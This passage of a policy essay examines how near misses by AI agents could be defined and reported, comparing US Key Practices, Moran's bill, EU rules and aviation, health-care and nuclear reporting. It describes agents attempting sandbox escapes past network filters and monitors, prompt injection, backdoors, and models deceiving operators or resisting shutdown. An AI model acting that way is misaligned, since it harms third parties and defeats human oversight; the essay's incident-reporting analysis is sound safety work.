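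The federal agencies' Key Practices set a much lower bar for a control near-miss, requiring only a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. This could widen reporting considerably, since engineers can foresee many incidents that are unlikely to happen.

The two definitions also differ in the event that nearly happened. In aviation, it is an accident in which people are hurt or an aircraft is damaged. For AI agents, it is a control incident, which, in the wording that National Law Review reproduces, occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these measures to define the task or to ensure human oversight. A control incident may itself be harmless, so a control near-miss can be two steps away from harm.

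The agencies' examples of control incidents go beyond hacking to include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments. But the phrase "explicit or implicit policies" makes the number of near misses depend on each operator's own rules. A company that lets its test agents browse the whole internet has fewer forbidden connections to record than one that permits only ten addresses. The agencies recommend the stricter arrangement, so a company that follows their advice will probably find more near misses.

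### Agents that follow an attacker's orders

The Key Practices use "uninstructed" to mean that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, such as one to send data elsewhere, the agencies treat this as prompt injection and the action as instructed. They also treat an action as instructed when it results from a backdoor that someone deliberately built into the model. Neither prompt injection nor a deliberate backdoor counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

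Hoefer defends this exclusion. He writes that a hijacked agent and an agent that crosses a boundary unprompted may produce similar headlines, but someone is trying to make the hijacked agent misbehave, whereas nobody told the other one to. The co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, disagrees. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* he calls the exclusion a blind spot for organisations that might be harmed. His firm sells security services to such organisations, but the objection holds regardless of that interest.

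The exclusion makes sense for measuring how often agents depart from their instructions. It works less well for measuring how often safeguards fail, because the same network filter has to stop the agent whoever gave the order. It also means that a company has to investigate whether a hidden instruction caused the behaviour before it can decide whether to report it. NIST may fill part of the gap elsewhere. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

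The Vanguard USA reports that the Key Practices are voluntary and that CISA says they are meant particularly for agents that companies have not yet released, including ones "with reduced safeguards". Lawyers writing in National Law Review still expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, and their definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. An insurer might therefore ask a company for last year's count of control near-misses before any regulator does.

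### Lists of events, and the Moran bill

The other approach is to list the events that must be reported, whatever the probability of harm. Section 830.5 of the US aviation rules, in the government's online edition, eCFR, requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident or any of the events it lists. The first is "Flight control system malfunction or failure". Others include a required crew member being too ill or injured to work, and a fire in flight. After a fire, the pilot doesn't have to estimate how close the aircraft came to crashing, because the rule covers every in-flight fire.

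Nuclear operators report under a similar list. One entry, which Ortega quotes, is any event that led to "manual or automatic actuation" of certain safety systems, including the one that shuts down the reactor. Operators therefore have to report when a safeguard works. An AI regulator could copy this by requiring a report whenever an emergency shutdown stops an agent. But lists don't always avoid counterfactuals. The entry about the backup cooling system depends on what "could have" gone wrong with it.

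In Congress, Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. In July the bill was with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with no amendments, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The Department of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to decide which models and developers it covers. Those developers would then have to report anything on a list in the bill:

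- behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting" to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems;
- theft of model weights, attempted theft with a "credible prospect" of success, or signs that a model is trying to copy its own weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
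- evidence that a model, without prompting, can greatly speed up AI research, where the developer sees serious implications for security or public safety;
- serious harm that was "reasonably likely to occur" and did not, for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards;
- anything else relating to serious harm that Commerce adds by regulation.

Only the fifth item specifically describes a near miss, and it covers less than the EU's definition. It applies only to an event "prevented only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards, controls, or mitigations" of the developer, so it doesn't cover a danger stopped by the developer's own filter. The bill's examples of such circumstances are the conduct of a third party, a user who lacked the ability or intent to cause harm, and "other fortuity".

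The first item makes up for that, because it covers attempts even if the filter stops them. It also has no threshold of seriousness or likelihood, unlike the items on stolen weights and lucky escapes. The capability items require no event at all, so a developer could have to report what a model can do before anyone has tried to misuse it.

The bill combines this broad reporting duty with a safe harbour. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information in it to regulate or punish that company. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent harm, and a plaintiff could still sue over the event with evidence from elsewhere. A developer that broke the reporting rules would risk civil penalties of up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Because the duty applies when a developer "knows,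 or reasonably believes" that something on the list has happened, an honest mistake might be a defence.

According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Moran has since backed a second route, a bill planned with Ted Lieu that would require companies to report incidents and would let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous models shut down.

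### Ortega's test, applied to his own definition

Ortega thinks a company needs "a clear algorithm" for deciding whether to report, meaning a procedure staff can follow quickly and without experts. Aviation's list mostly meets this standard. The OECD's wording does not meet it, in his view, and NIS2's "could have compromised" would presumably fall short for the same reason.

His own definition, any event that weakens a claim in a company's national security case, works well when the claim is specific, as in his substation example, where nobody needs to debate what might have happened.

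It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a blocked connection. Suppose the developer has written such a case for its test agents. A filter that stops an attempt to connect supports a claim that the agents cannot get out of the sandbox, but the attempt contradicts a claim that they stay within their assigned tasks. Two companies could therefore see identical events, and only the one that made the second claim would have to report.

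The word "weakens" also has no lower limit. Taken literally, it covers any event that makes a claim even slightly less likely to be true, and almost any surprise does that. Ortega accepts that some events will remain hard to classify even when a case is available.

To deal with companies that make too few claims, he suggests that every case should include broad ones, such as that the system "does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Broad claims cover events that nobody foresaw, but to decide whether an event weakens one, an incident team has to answer roughly the same question as under the OECD's definition. His definition gives a clear procedure only to the extent that the claims are narrow, and narrow claims miss some events.

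Numerical claims might work better. A developer could state that fewer than one agent run in a thousand will get past the first safeguard and none will get past the second. Staff could check both claims against the logs, and a regulator could argue about the numbers before the tests began.

### An example with 10,000 agent runs

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs an AI agent 10,000 times in a test of hacking skill. In 200 runs, the agent tries to connect to a system outside its assigned target. A network filter, the first safeguard, stops 195 of these attempts. A monitor that shuts down suspicious runs, the second safeguard, stops four more. In the remaining run, the agent reaches another company's server but gives up after failing to log in, and nobody is harmed.

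The table applies the wording of each definition to these events, whether or not the rule it comes from would bind an AI company.

| Definition | Reportable events | What decides the number |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm only | 0 | Whether anyone was harmed |
| "Could have compromised" (NIS2) | 5 to 200 | Which safeguards the company imagines failing |
| "High probability" of harm (Annex 13) | 0 or 1 | What the agent would have done on the outside server |
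| Control incident or near-miss (Key Practices) | 5 to 200, all voluntary | Whether an attempt that the filter stopped carried a foreseeable risk |
| Attempts (Moran's bill) | Up to 200 | Whether each connection was an attempt at unauthorised access, and whether the exemption for evaluations applies |
| Harm avoided by luck (Moran's bill) | 0 or 1 | Whether serious harm was reasonably likely |
| A list with two entries: contact with an outside system, and any shutdown by the monitor | 5 | The logs |

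The 195 attempts that the filter stopped account for almost all of the variation. Under the open wording, a company that imagines both safeguards failing will count all of them. A company that imagines only the filter failing has to guess what the monitor would have done. The monitor caught four of the five attempts that reached it. At that rate, it would have stopped 156 of the 195 and missed 39. Five attempts are far too few to trust that rate, and even if it were exact, the company wouldn't know which 39 attempts to report.

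The Key Practices produce the same range in a different way. The five agents that got past the filter arguably compromised a control, which would make all five control incidents. On a stricter reading, only the agent that reached the outside server compromised a control, and the other four are near-misses. Either way the total is five, provided that the company considers the actions significant. The other 195 count if a risk was "reasonably foreseeable", and the company would find it hard to argue that it wasn't, because its filter had just let through one attempt in forty.

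If the agent that reached the outside server was obeying an instruction hidden in a file it had downloaded, the exclusion for attackers would remove its run from the count. The company could then be sharing reports of up to 199 attempts that its safeguards had stopped, while the one that succeeded would fall under another reporting scheme.

Moran's bill would require Commerce to minimise duplication and undue burden, so a company with 200 reportable events might be able to cover the 195 attempts with the same cause in one report. The short list at the bottom of the table avoids the problem, and any two engineers using it on the same logs would count five reportable events. But the list ignores the filter, so if the agent had found a new technique that the filter stopped only by chance, the company would have nothing to report.

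### A refused request

Someone asks a chatbot for help making a dangerous pathogen, and the chatbot refuses. In ordinary language this could be a near miss, since a safeguard may have prevented harm. A popular service might receive such requests constantly.

Most of the definitions exclude the refusal. It is not a control incident, because the model did what its developer wanted. It gives no reason to doubt a claim that the model is safe, and may even support that claim. The clause on lucky escapes in Moran's bill doesn't apply when the developer's own safeguard worked. A regulator with a broader rule might exempt routine refusals, as Germany exempts malware that a standard scanner catches.

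The result changes if the chatbot gives a usable answer but the person lacks the skill to follow it. Only the user's incompetence, which the bill gives as an example of luck, prevented the harm. A refusal could also be worth reporting if it came on the fifth attempt, with a new trick that had nearly worked. Other developers would want to know about the trick, which under the German notes would be a reason to report it.

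### A successful attack in a simulation

Suppose an agent breaks into a simulated bank during a test. No real bank was at risk, and the developer may have built the test to see whether the agent could do it. If companies had to report every such success, they would have a reason to run fewer tests.

The FRONTIER Act's deception clause exempts this sort of event because it covers deception of the developer only "outside a designed evaluation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Moran's exemption is harder to use. The behaviour must arise solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model must not be in production, and the behaviour must not be "indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". Developers run these tests largely to learn how a model will behave once people use it, so a realistic test is less likely to qualify for the exemption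 than an artificial one. The exemption also applies only to the item on evading control. If the simulated robbery shows that the model could materially help with serious attacks on real infrastructure, the developer may still have to report that capability.

Cybersecurity has a similar problem with honeypots, which are decoy computers that companies set up to watch intruders. Schmitz-Berndt points out that a break-in to a honeypot could count as an incident even though it can do no damage in a closed system. She argues that it can still deserve a report because the same attack could severely threaten an organisation that uses the same software with real data. This argument also applies to a simulated bank if real banks use the systems that the simulation copied.

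A company can also be wrong about what is simulated. In some of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, its models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, as TechRadar describes. An exemption for simulations would need to depend on which systems the agent's actions reached, regardless of the test plan.

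### A flaw that nobody has used

The last case is the unpatched software relay in the sandbox. An engineer finds the flaw before any agent has tried to use it, so it is a hazard, not a near miss. The European Union's NIS2 Directive separates the two by defining a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" and a near miss as an event.

A regulator can extend a duty to report events so that it also covers poor maintenance. In March 2021 attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software, and Microsoft released fixes on 2 March. EU data protection law requires organisations to report breaches of personal data, and German regulators agreed that a company had to file a report if intruders had got in. Bavaria's regulator went further, as Schmitz-Berndt recounts. It required a report from any organisation that had not installed the fixes by 9 March, even if nobody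 had touched its data. Critics objected to this broader requirement.

Other rules deliberately cover hazards. The nuclear operator whose secondary containment was out of action for eight hours reported the outage even though no accident had begun. Moran's clause on lucky escapes might also cover hazards, because it applies to "any circumstance" in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only chance prevented it. A flaw left open for months while thousands of capable agents ran alongside it could fit that description. It probably would not fit if the engineer had found it the day after installation, before the first agent started.

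## What near-miss reporting has achieved in other industries

Defining near misses is useful only if they help predict worse events and people report them honestly. Other industries have decades of experience with both, and their results differ considerably.

### Whether minor events warn of major ones

The idea that near misses have the same causes as serious accidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. If all 330 have the same causes, a factory can learn from the harmless ones before someone is seriously injured.

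Heinrich's evidence for the ratio was weak. He worked largely from insurance claims and factory owners' records, which are poor sources for counting accidents that hurt nobody. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, points out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the figures because the original files are missing. He also rejects the conclusion many managers drew from the ratio, that a company with fewer minor accidents will have proportionally fewer serious ones.

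An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken a good record on personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. The explosion happened after a tower was overfilled with flammable liquid, and BP could not have judged that risk from a drop in slips and cuts.

Minor and major events can share causes even if Heinrich's ratio is wrong. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) tested this on British railways in *Accident versus near miss causation*. They sorted the causes of near misses, equipment damage, and injuries or deaths into 21 types. Only three types differed significantly in frequency across the three groups of events. Bellamy (2015), in *Exploring the relationship between major hazard, fatal and non-fatal accidents*, studied about 23,000 serious workplace accidents in the Netherlands and found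 that the proportion of deaths depended heavily on the hazard. She concluded that a company can learn about large accidents from small ones, provided both involve the same hazard.

The ratio of near misses to harm seems to vary across industries, and even within one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm. It also cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% did major harm. That is fewer than five harmless incidents for each harmful one. Part of the gap between these figures probably comes from differences in what people choose to report.

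For AI, this suggests keeping different kinds of near misses separate. An agent's near escape through a flawed software relay is good evidence that another agent could escape the same way, but it is very little evidence about whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen. A company that added both kinds together and watched the total fall could make BP's mistake.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

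In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly after the controller cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way of warning TWA's.

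The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a reporting programme. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1975 the agency therefore arranged for NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it reports.

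Someone who files a report puts their name and contact details on a strip at the top so NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then date-stamp the strip and return it without keeping a copy, so the database doesn't contain the name. The FAA's rules bar it from using a report in enforcement unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the name attached.

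The stamped strip also gives the reporter some protection if the FAA learns of the event in another way. According to a comparison of reporting schemes by the software vendor TinyFish, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that the person reported within ten days, but not for crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. The waiver also covers licence suspensions, but the FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule.

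ASRS analysts look for fixable hazards and alert whoever is responsible, such as an airport with misleading taxiway signs or the maker of a confusing cockpit display. They also publish a monthly newsletter of anonymised accounts. The nine-industry study that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* is based on calls ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It cites research that found ASRS regularly gives feedback on hazards and has collected information that no other source had. Most of the resulting fixes are local, such as clearer paint on a taxiway or a corrected chart, and their effect could not be detected in national accident figures.

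Flying became much safer after 1975, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to ASRS. Over the same period, airlines installed devices that warn of approaching ground and of other aircraft, bought more reliable engines, and changed how crews train and work together. No comparable group of American airlines went without ASRS. The number of reports doesn't show its effect either, because that number depends on how willing people are to write them. The case for ASRS therefore rests mostly on particular hazards it revealed, which are decent evidence that it helps but don't show how much.

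The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design for American railways, with much less success. Its confidential system for reporting close calls is also run by NASA, but according to the same study, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it wasn't working. Having a trusted recipient was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to participate.

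### Reports without investigation in health care

Hospitals borrowed incident reporting from aviation around the turn of the century. They built forms, databases and categories, but *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that they left out the investigation and follow-up that made reporting work. As Macrae puts it, "we collect too much and do too little." Airlines had investigated serious events for decades before they built systems for collecting reports. A report of one defective wire could lead to checks on every aircraft of that type because people already had the job of investigating it and acting on what they found.

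The official British definition covered any unintended or unexpected incident that "could have or did lead to harm". Macrae thinks this was a missed chance to tell staff which risks mattered most. Without priorities, staff reported what was common, and falls made up about a fifth of all reports nationally. He would prefer specific criteria that change as people learn more and include precursors such as missing equipment or too few staff. He would also add a category for anything else that looks important.

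Macrae also warns against treating the number of reports as a measure of safety. Reports of one kind of event may decline because a hospital has fixed the problem, because staff have stopped noticing it, or because they are tired of filling in forms. If staff keep reporting the same event, they are reporting well, but the hospital is failing to learn from their reports. A regulator that ranked AI companies by their near-miss counts would have the same problem interpreting them.

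He accepts reports that are short or partly wrong, because early accounts of an accident usually contain mistakes. The form only has to establish that something deserves investigation, such as a patient receiving another patient's medicine. He thinks reports should go to a safety team independent of line managers, and that managers should then have to account for the improvements they make. This supports Kara's call for independent investigations and for checks that developers fix what went wrong. His view of short reports also makes the brief ones required by California's SB 53 seem less inadequate, provided someone follows them up.

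Others in medicine draw different conclusions from the same record. A physician writing on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog estimated that staff time spent on incident reports cost his hospital $1.6 million a year, and thought the reports yielded few useful insights. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, is more hopeful. It comes from a research group that had analysed over 50,000 written reports from general practice and similar services in England and Wales, and had developed a method for drawing lessons from them. It agrees with Macrae that more reports are not an end in themselves. Macrae's article is an expert's argument, not a trial, so it can't prove that better investigation would have made hospitals safer. But neither the blog post nor the reply gives a reason to collect reports that nobody plans to investigate.

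### When luck looks like safety

Even people who know about a near miss may learn the wrong thing from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures, because managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer. The paper concerns near misses in which chance helped prevent failure.

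In the first of three studies, participants judged a manager in charge of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but one group read that the mission had succeeded, another that it had escaped failure by luck, and a third that it had failed. Participants judged mostly by the outcome, rating the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

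In the second study, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on in dangerous weather. Everyone saw the same data on how often the rover failed in such conditions. According to the paper's electronic companion, Dillon and Tinsley also gave one group a paragraph about earlier near misses, which the control group didn't see. The danger felt smaller to the participants who read it, and they were more likely to choose the riskier option.

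Surviving a risk is some evidence that the risk is low, but usually much weaker evidence than people think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent that gets past a network filter has a 10% chance of doing serious damage. The chance that five such agents in a row do none is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the true risk is only 1%, the chance is about 95%. Five harmless escapes are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, so they give little reason to stop worrying about the filter.

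How people describe a near miss can change how they react to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested this with scenarios that included a household facing a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

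These were mostly decisions about imaginary events, so they don't show how a safety team would behave with real logs and months to think, but they are relevant to what a report should contain. If a company writes "the agent reached an outside server and no harm resulted", managers may take that as good news. They are less likely to if the company adds that the agent stopped only because one password attempt failed. Someone outside the team that ran the test is probably better placed to insist on that detail.

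### Compulsion and who receives the reports

A reporting system can aim to help people learn or to hold someone responsible for harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* covers nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. It finds that few systems try to do both, because the two aims call for opposite designs. A pilot will not volunteer a mistake to an agency that might fine her, but a regulator that promises never to fine anyone has trouble enforcing the rules. The study suggests that a country that wants both may need more than one system.

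Across the nine industries, governments mostly require reports of serious harm and leave near misses to voluntary reporting. The study does not rule out a duty to report near misses, and nuclear operators must already report some harmless events. But the study finds a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. On this evidence, a duty to report near misses would be poorly designed if it came with fines for the near miss itself. Fines for failing to report may work, according to the study.

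Mandatory reporting does have some measurable results. The study cites Kesari (2023), who found that identity theft complaints were about 10% lower, on average, in states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by a further 13%. These results suggest that companies may take better precautions when they have an enforceable duty to report.

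Car manufacturers went further when the rules about safety defects were vague. They denied that defects existed, gave the regulator confusing answers, and insisted that problems were unrelated to safety. One later recalled its vehicles over the issue the regulator had identified. This is a concern for AI reporting, because a rule requiring companies to report whatever "could have" caused harm leaves far more room for denial than a rule about defective parts.

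The study favours a recipient with no regulatory powers when the purpose is learning, as did the adviser to the nuclear institute. Such an agency is easier to trust and has less reason to discourage reports than a regulator, which may fear that a long list of near misses will make its own oversight look poor. In the United States, NIST comes closest to NASA's role, and the federal Key Practices already name it as a recipient of voluntary reports. The EU's AI Office would be a less natural choice because it enforces the AI Act against the companies that would be reporting.

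### How a frank report becomes evidence

Suppose an engineer writes after a near miss, "We knew about the flaw in the relay in March and did not fix it." Other developers would learn more from that sentence than from a long, careful summary. But if another agent gets out through the relay in June and damages a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers will want the sentence as evidence. To win a negligence claim, they generally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a danger it had described in writing. A prosecutor could also use the report to show that managers knew of the risk.

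Companies that fear litigation may report less or write less down. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites research that such firms may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with little to work with. In one survey it cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports from opposing lawyers. These are only stated intentions, but such protection would plausibly increase reporting.

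AI companies seem to have the same problem. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, wrote eight years after starting work on it that efforts to gather safety data had probably reached an impasse. He thinks progress depends on closer work between companies' legal and engineering departments. Investors may also make companies more cautious. According to a photo caption in Hoefer's article, Anthropic filed papers for a planned stock market listing in October 2026, the same month it disclosed its model's visa applications. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if they think its statements to investors left out something important, so its lawyers will read every incident report with that risk in mind.

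### What a safe harbour would protect

People who argue about safe harbours for companies often have different protections in mind. The weakest bars a regulator from punishing the reporter over what the report reveals, as the FAA's rules do for pilots. A stronger version keeps the report out of court. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for certain reports that hospitals send to specialist safety organisations, although an injured patient can still use the ordinary medical record. The strongest would cancel liability for the event itself, so the hospital in the example could not sue however good its other evidence was.

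Moran's bill combines the first two protections and leaves the right to sue intact. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from legal liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework", which would need careful drafting to avoid becoming the third. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests an incentive that doesn't depend on immunity. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages for as long as they took part in good faith. A company that hid its near misses would then lose money even if no law required it to report them.

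GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to get candid reports early. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI companies need before they will be frank. It could cover only near misses for a fixed period, while an independent team compared the reports with the companies' logs to see what had been missing before. Kara's separate recommendation on preserving data would matter a great deal here, because if a court can't see the report, an injured person has to rely on the logs. A safe harbour would be far more harmful if the company could delete those logs.

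Critics of immunity object that it shields negligence, because the company with the most careless engineers has the most to report and so gains the most protection. They add that it might file damaging facts with the government to make them harder to use against it. Supporters can answer that the victim loses nothing, since the company would never have written the report without the safe harbour. This answer works well when the same facts are available elsewhere, as they often are in a hospital. It is weaker when an agent gets out of a sandbox, because the developer may hold all the evidence, and the victim's lawyers may not know which of millions of log entries to ask for.

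Limiting the safe harbour to near misses removes some of the conflict, because nobody has been hurt at the time of the report and so nobody has a claim to lose. The conflict returns if the same flaw later injures someone and the old report is the best proof that the company knew about it. The FAA does not waive penalties for deliberate violations or repeat offenders. As a compromise, an AI law could similarly withdraw protection from a company that reported a flaw but failed to fix it by an agreed date.

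The limits of any protection for reports would have to be clear before anyone relied on them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. A company unsure whether an event counts as a near miss is also unsure whether its report is protected, and its lawyers will tend to assume it isn't.

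### A few companies instead of thousands of pilots

Anonymity works in aviation partly because there are so many pilots. A report that a crew misread a chart near Denver could come from any of thousands of them. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and anybody who follows the industry could tell which of them had reported that several hundred agents escaped through a software relay. Removing the company's name would protect it only if the event was too ordinary to recognise, and other developers have the least need to hear about ordinary events.

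A pilot also reports on a system that mostly belongs to somebody else. If poor signs at an airport confuse her, the airport has to replace them, and her immunity doesn't protect the airport or the airline from a lawsuit. By contrast, an AI company that reports a defect in its own sandbox owns that defect. ASRS mainly protects individuals, which matters when people cite it as a precedent for giving companies legal protection.

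Competition can also discourage companies from sharing information. Airlines have long accepted that one company's crash frightens every airline's passengers, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* notes that AI developers have been reluctant to share even technical details about their models and training data. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the forum's members were using their information-sharing agreement. The railways' experience suggests that companies can stay out of a well-designed voluntary system for years if they see no benefit in it.

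Recent events give some support to this worry. Bastians and Herbosch write that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. They blame this at least partly on legal uncertainty, and want the EU to read the existing duty more broadly and strengthen the incentives for voluntary reports.

In an analogy with aviation reporting, AI engineers are closer to pilots than their employers are. The large developers employ thousands of people, several of whom may see the same blocked escape attempt by an AI system and disagree about how serious it was. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI version could let engineers, outside testers and contractors report directly to an agency with no power to punish them. A company would then find it harder to keep a near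 miss to itself, because it could not be sure that nobody else had reported it.

Such a channel would need strong protection against retaliation. Some of the FAA's programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. A report about one unusual test could identify a team of five, even if the agency removed every name. The agency would also need staff who could investigate the reports. The nine-industry study notes that AI researchers have not yet agreed on methods for investigating incidents, whereas aviation had its methods in place long before pilots began reporting to NASA.

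## How investigators estimate what would have happened if a safeguard had failed

When a network filter blocks an agent's connection, the log records the attempt but not what the agent would have done if it had connected. Investigators estimate this with counterfactual analysis, in which they change one stated fact, leave the rest of the event as it was, and estimate what would have followed. AI researchers have no agreed method for doing this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had one since 1979, and much of it would work for AI agents, though the numbers would be far less reliable.

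### Rebuilding the event

To estimate what would have happened if its sandbox had failed, the safety team at the company in the running example must first secure the evidence, because logs expire and models change. The federal Key Practices, as National Law Review describes them, tell companies to keep the model's weights, the versions saved during training, the test environment, and the sandbox and network logs, as far as the investigation needs them. Companies should also keep records of the actions that a safeguard rejected. These may be the most important records of a near miss, and a system that logs only completed actions would not contain them.

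*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also recommends preserving organisational records, such as who approved a design change and which risks the company had assumed. For example, that connection may have reached the filter only because somebody had widened the agent's permissions a month earlier. Cloud providers and other vendors may control the technical records, according to ExecutiveGov's account of a NIST workshop on AI incidents. MeriTalk reports that participants also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

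The team uses the records to put the agent's actions in order, from its instructions through each tool it used to the blocked connection and whatever it tried next. Then it lists the safeguards between the agent and the outside server. The filter blocked the connection, so the monitor behind it had nothing to catch. The lack of an alert in the log therefore doesn't show that the monitor would have worked, or even that it was switched on.

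NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives a nuclear example of this problem. A reactor shuts down without trouble, and operators don't need one of its backup cooling pumps. Twenty days later the pump fails a routine test, and engineers work out that it would also have failed on the day of the shutdown. Analysts search the plant's other reports, going back up to a year, to find such overlaps.

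The team now imagines its first change to the event. It can answer a narrow question: what if the filter had let this one connection through, with the monitor, the outside server and the agent's instructions as they were? The team doesn't assume that the monitor would have worked, but gives it the same chance of failing that it had that afternoon. "What if the sandbox had failed?" is too loose a question, because a sandbox usually consists of several safeguards, and an investigator who imagines all of them gone can make almost any event look like a disaster.

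### Event trees

An event tree is a diagram of what could have happened after a given event. It splits wherever things could have gone more than one way. For example, a monitor might or might not raise an alarm, and an agent might carry on or give up. Each path through the tree ends either in harm or without it.

Every branch has a conditional probability, which is the chance of taking that branch given everything that has already happened on the path. The probability of a whole path is the product of these:

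P(path) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

If the monitor misses one connection in five, and an undetected agent tries to break into the server three times in ten, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. To get the total chance of harm, the investigator adds the probabilities of all the paths that end in harm. This works because only one path can happen in any one incident.

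The total depends on where the tree starts. If it starts from the agent's attempt, and the filter has its usual chance of failing, the total is the conditional harm probability, the estimated chance of harm given that the observed event took place. If the investigator sets the filter to "failed", the total is the chance of harm if the filter had not worked. The second figure can be many times larger, so a report that gives only one has to specify which it is. A company that wanted to play down an event would presumably choose the first.

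### The nuclear precursor programme

In 1978 a review committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make more use of records from working nuclear plants when estimating the risk of accidents. The Three Mile Island accident followed in March 1979. That summer the commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

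The programme looks for events that could have severely damaged a reactor's core "if additional failures had occurred" (NRC 1999). Analysts enter the failures that did happen into a computer model of the plant, which contains event trees for many kinds of emergency, and calculate how likely core damage was, given those failures.

The calculation has two versions. If an emergency occurred, such as a loss of grid power, analysts estimate the chance of core damage given that emergency. If safety equipment was out of order but no emergency occurred, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The second version quantifies what this vocabulary calls a hazard, so analysts can compare a broken pump with a violent storm on one scale.

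The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event as a precursor if the estimated probability of core damage was at least one in a million (10⁻⁶). At one in a thousand (10⁻³), the event is a significant precursor, and the NRC includes it in reports to Congress. As of July 2024, the latest significant precursor on the NRC's list was from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to have cracked nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head, among other faults. Analysts put the probability of core damage in that case at 6 in 1,000.

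For emergencies, the lower threshold can rise above one in a million, in which case an event must be worse than a reference fault at the same plant. The reference fault is the lasting loss of either the plant's normal water supply or the condenser that carries away its heat. In March 2024, a transformer fire triggered an automatic shutdown at the Waterford plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) put the risk at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. An AI regulator could use a similar reference event, such as an ordinary failure that every developer knows how to handle.

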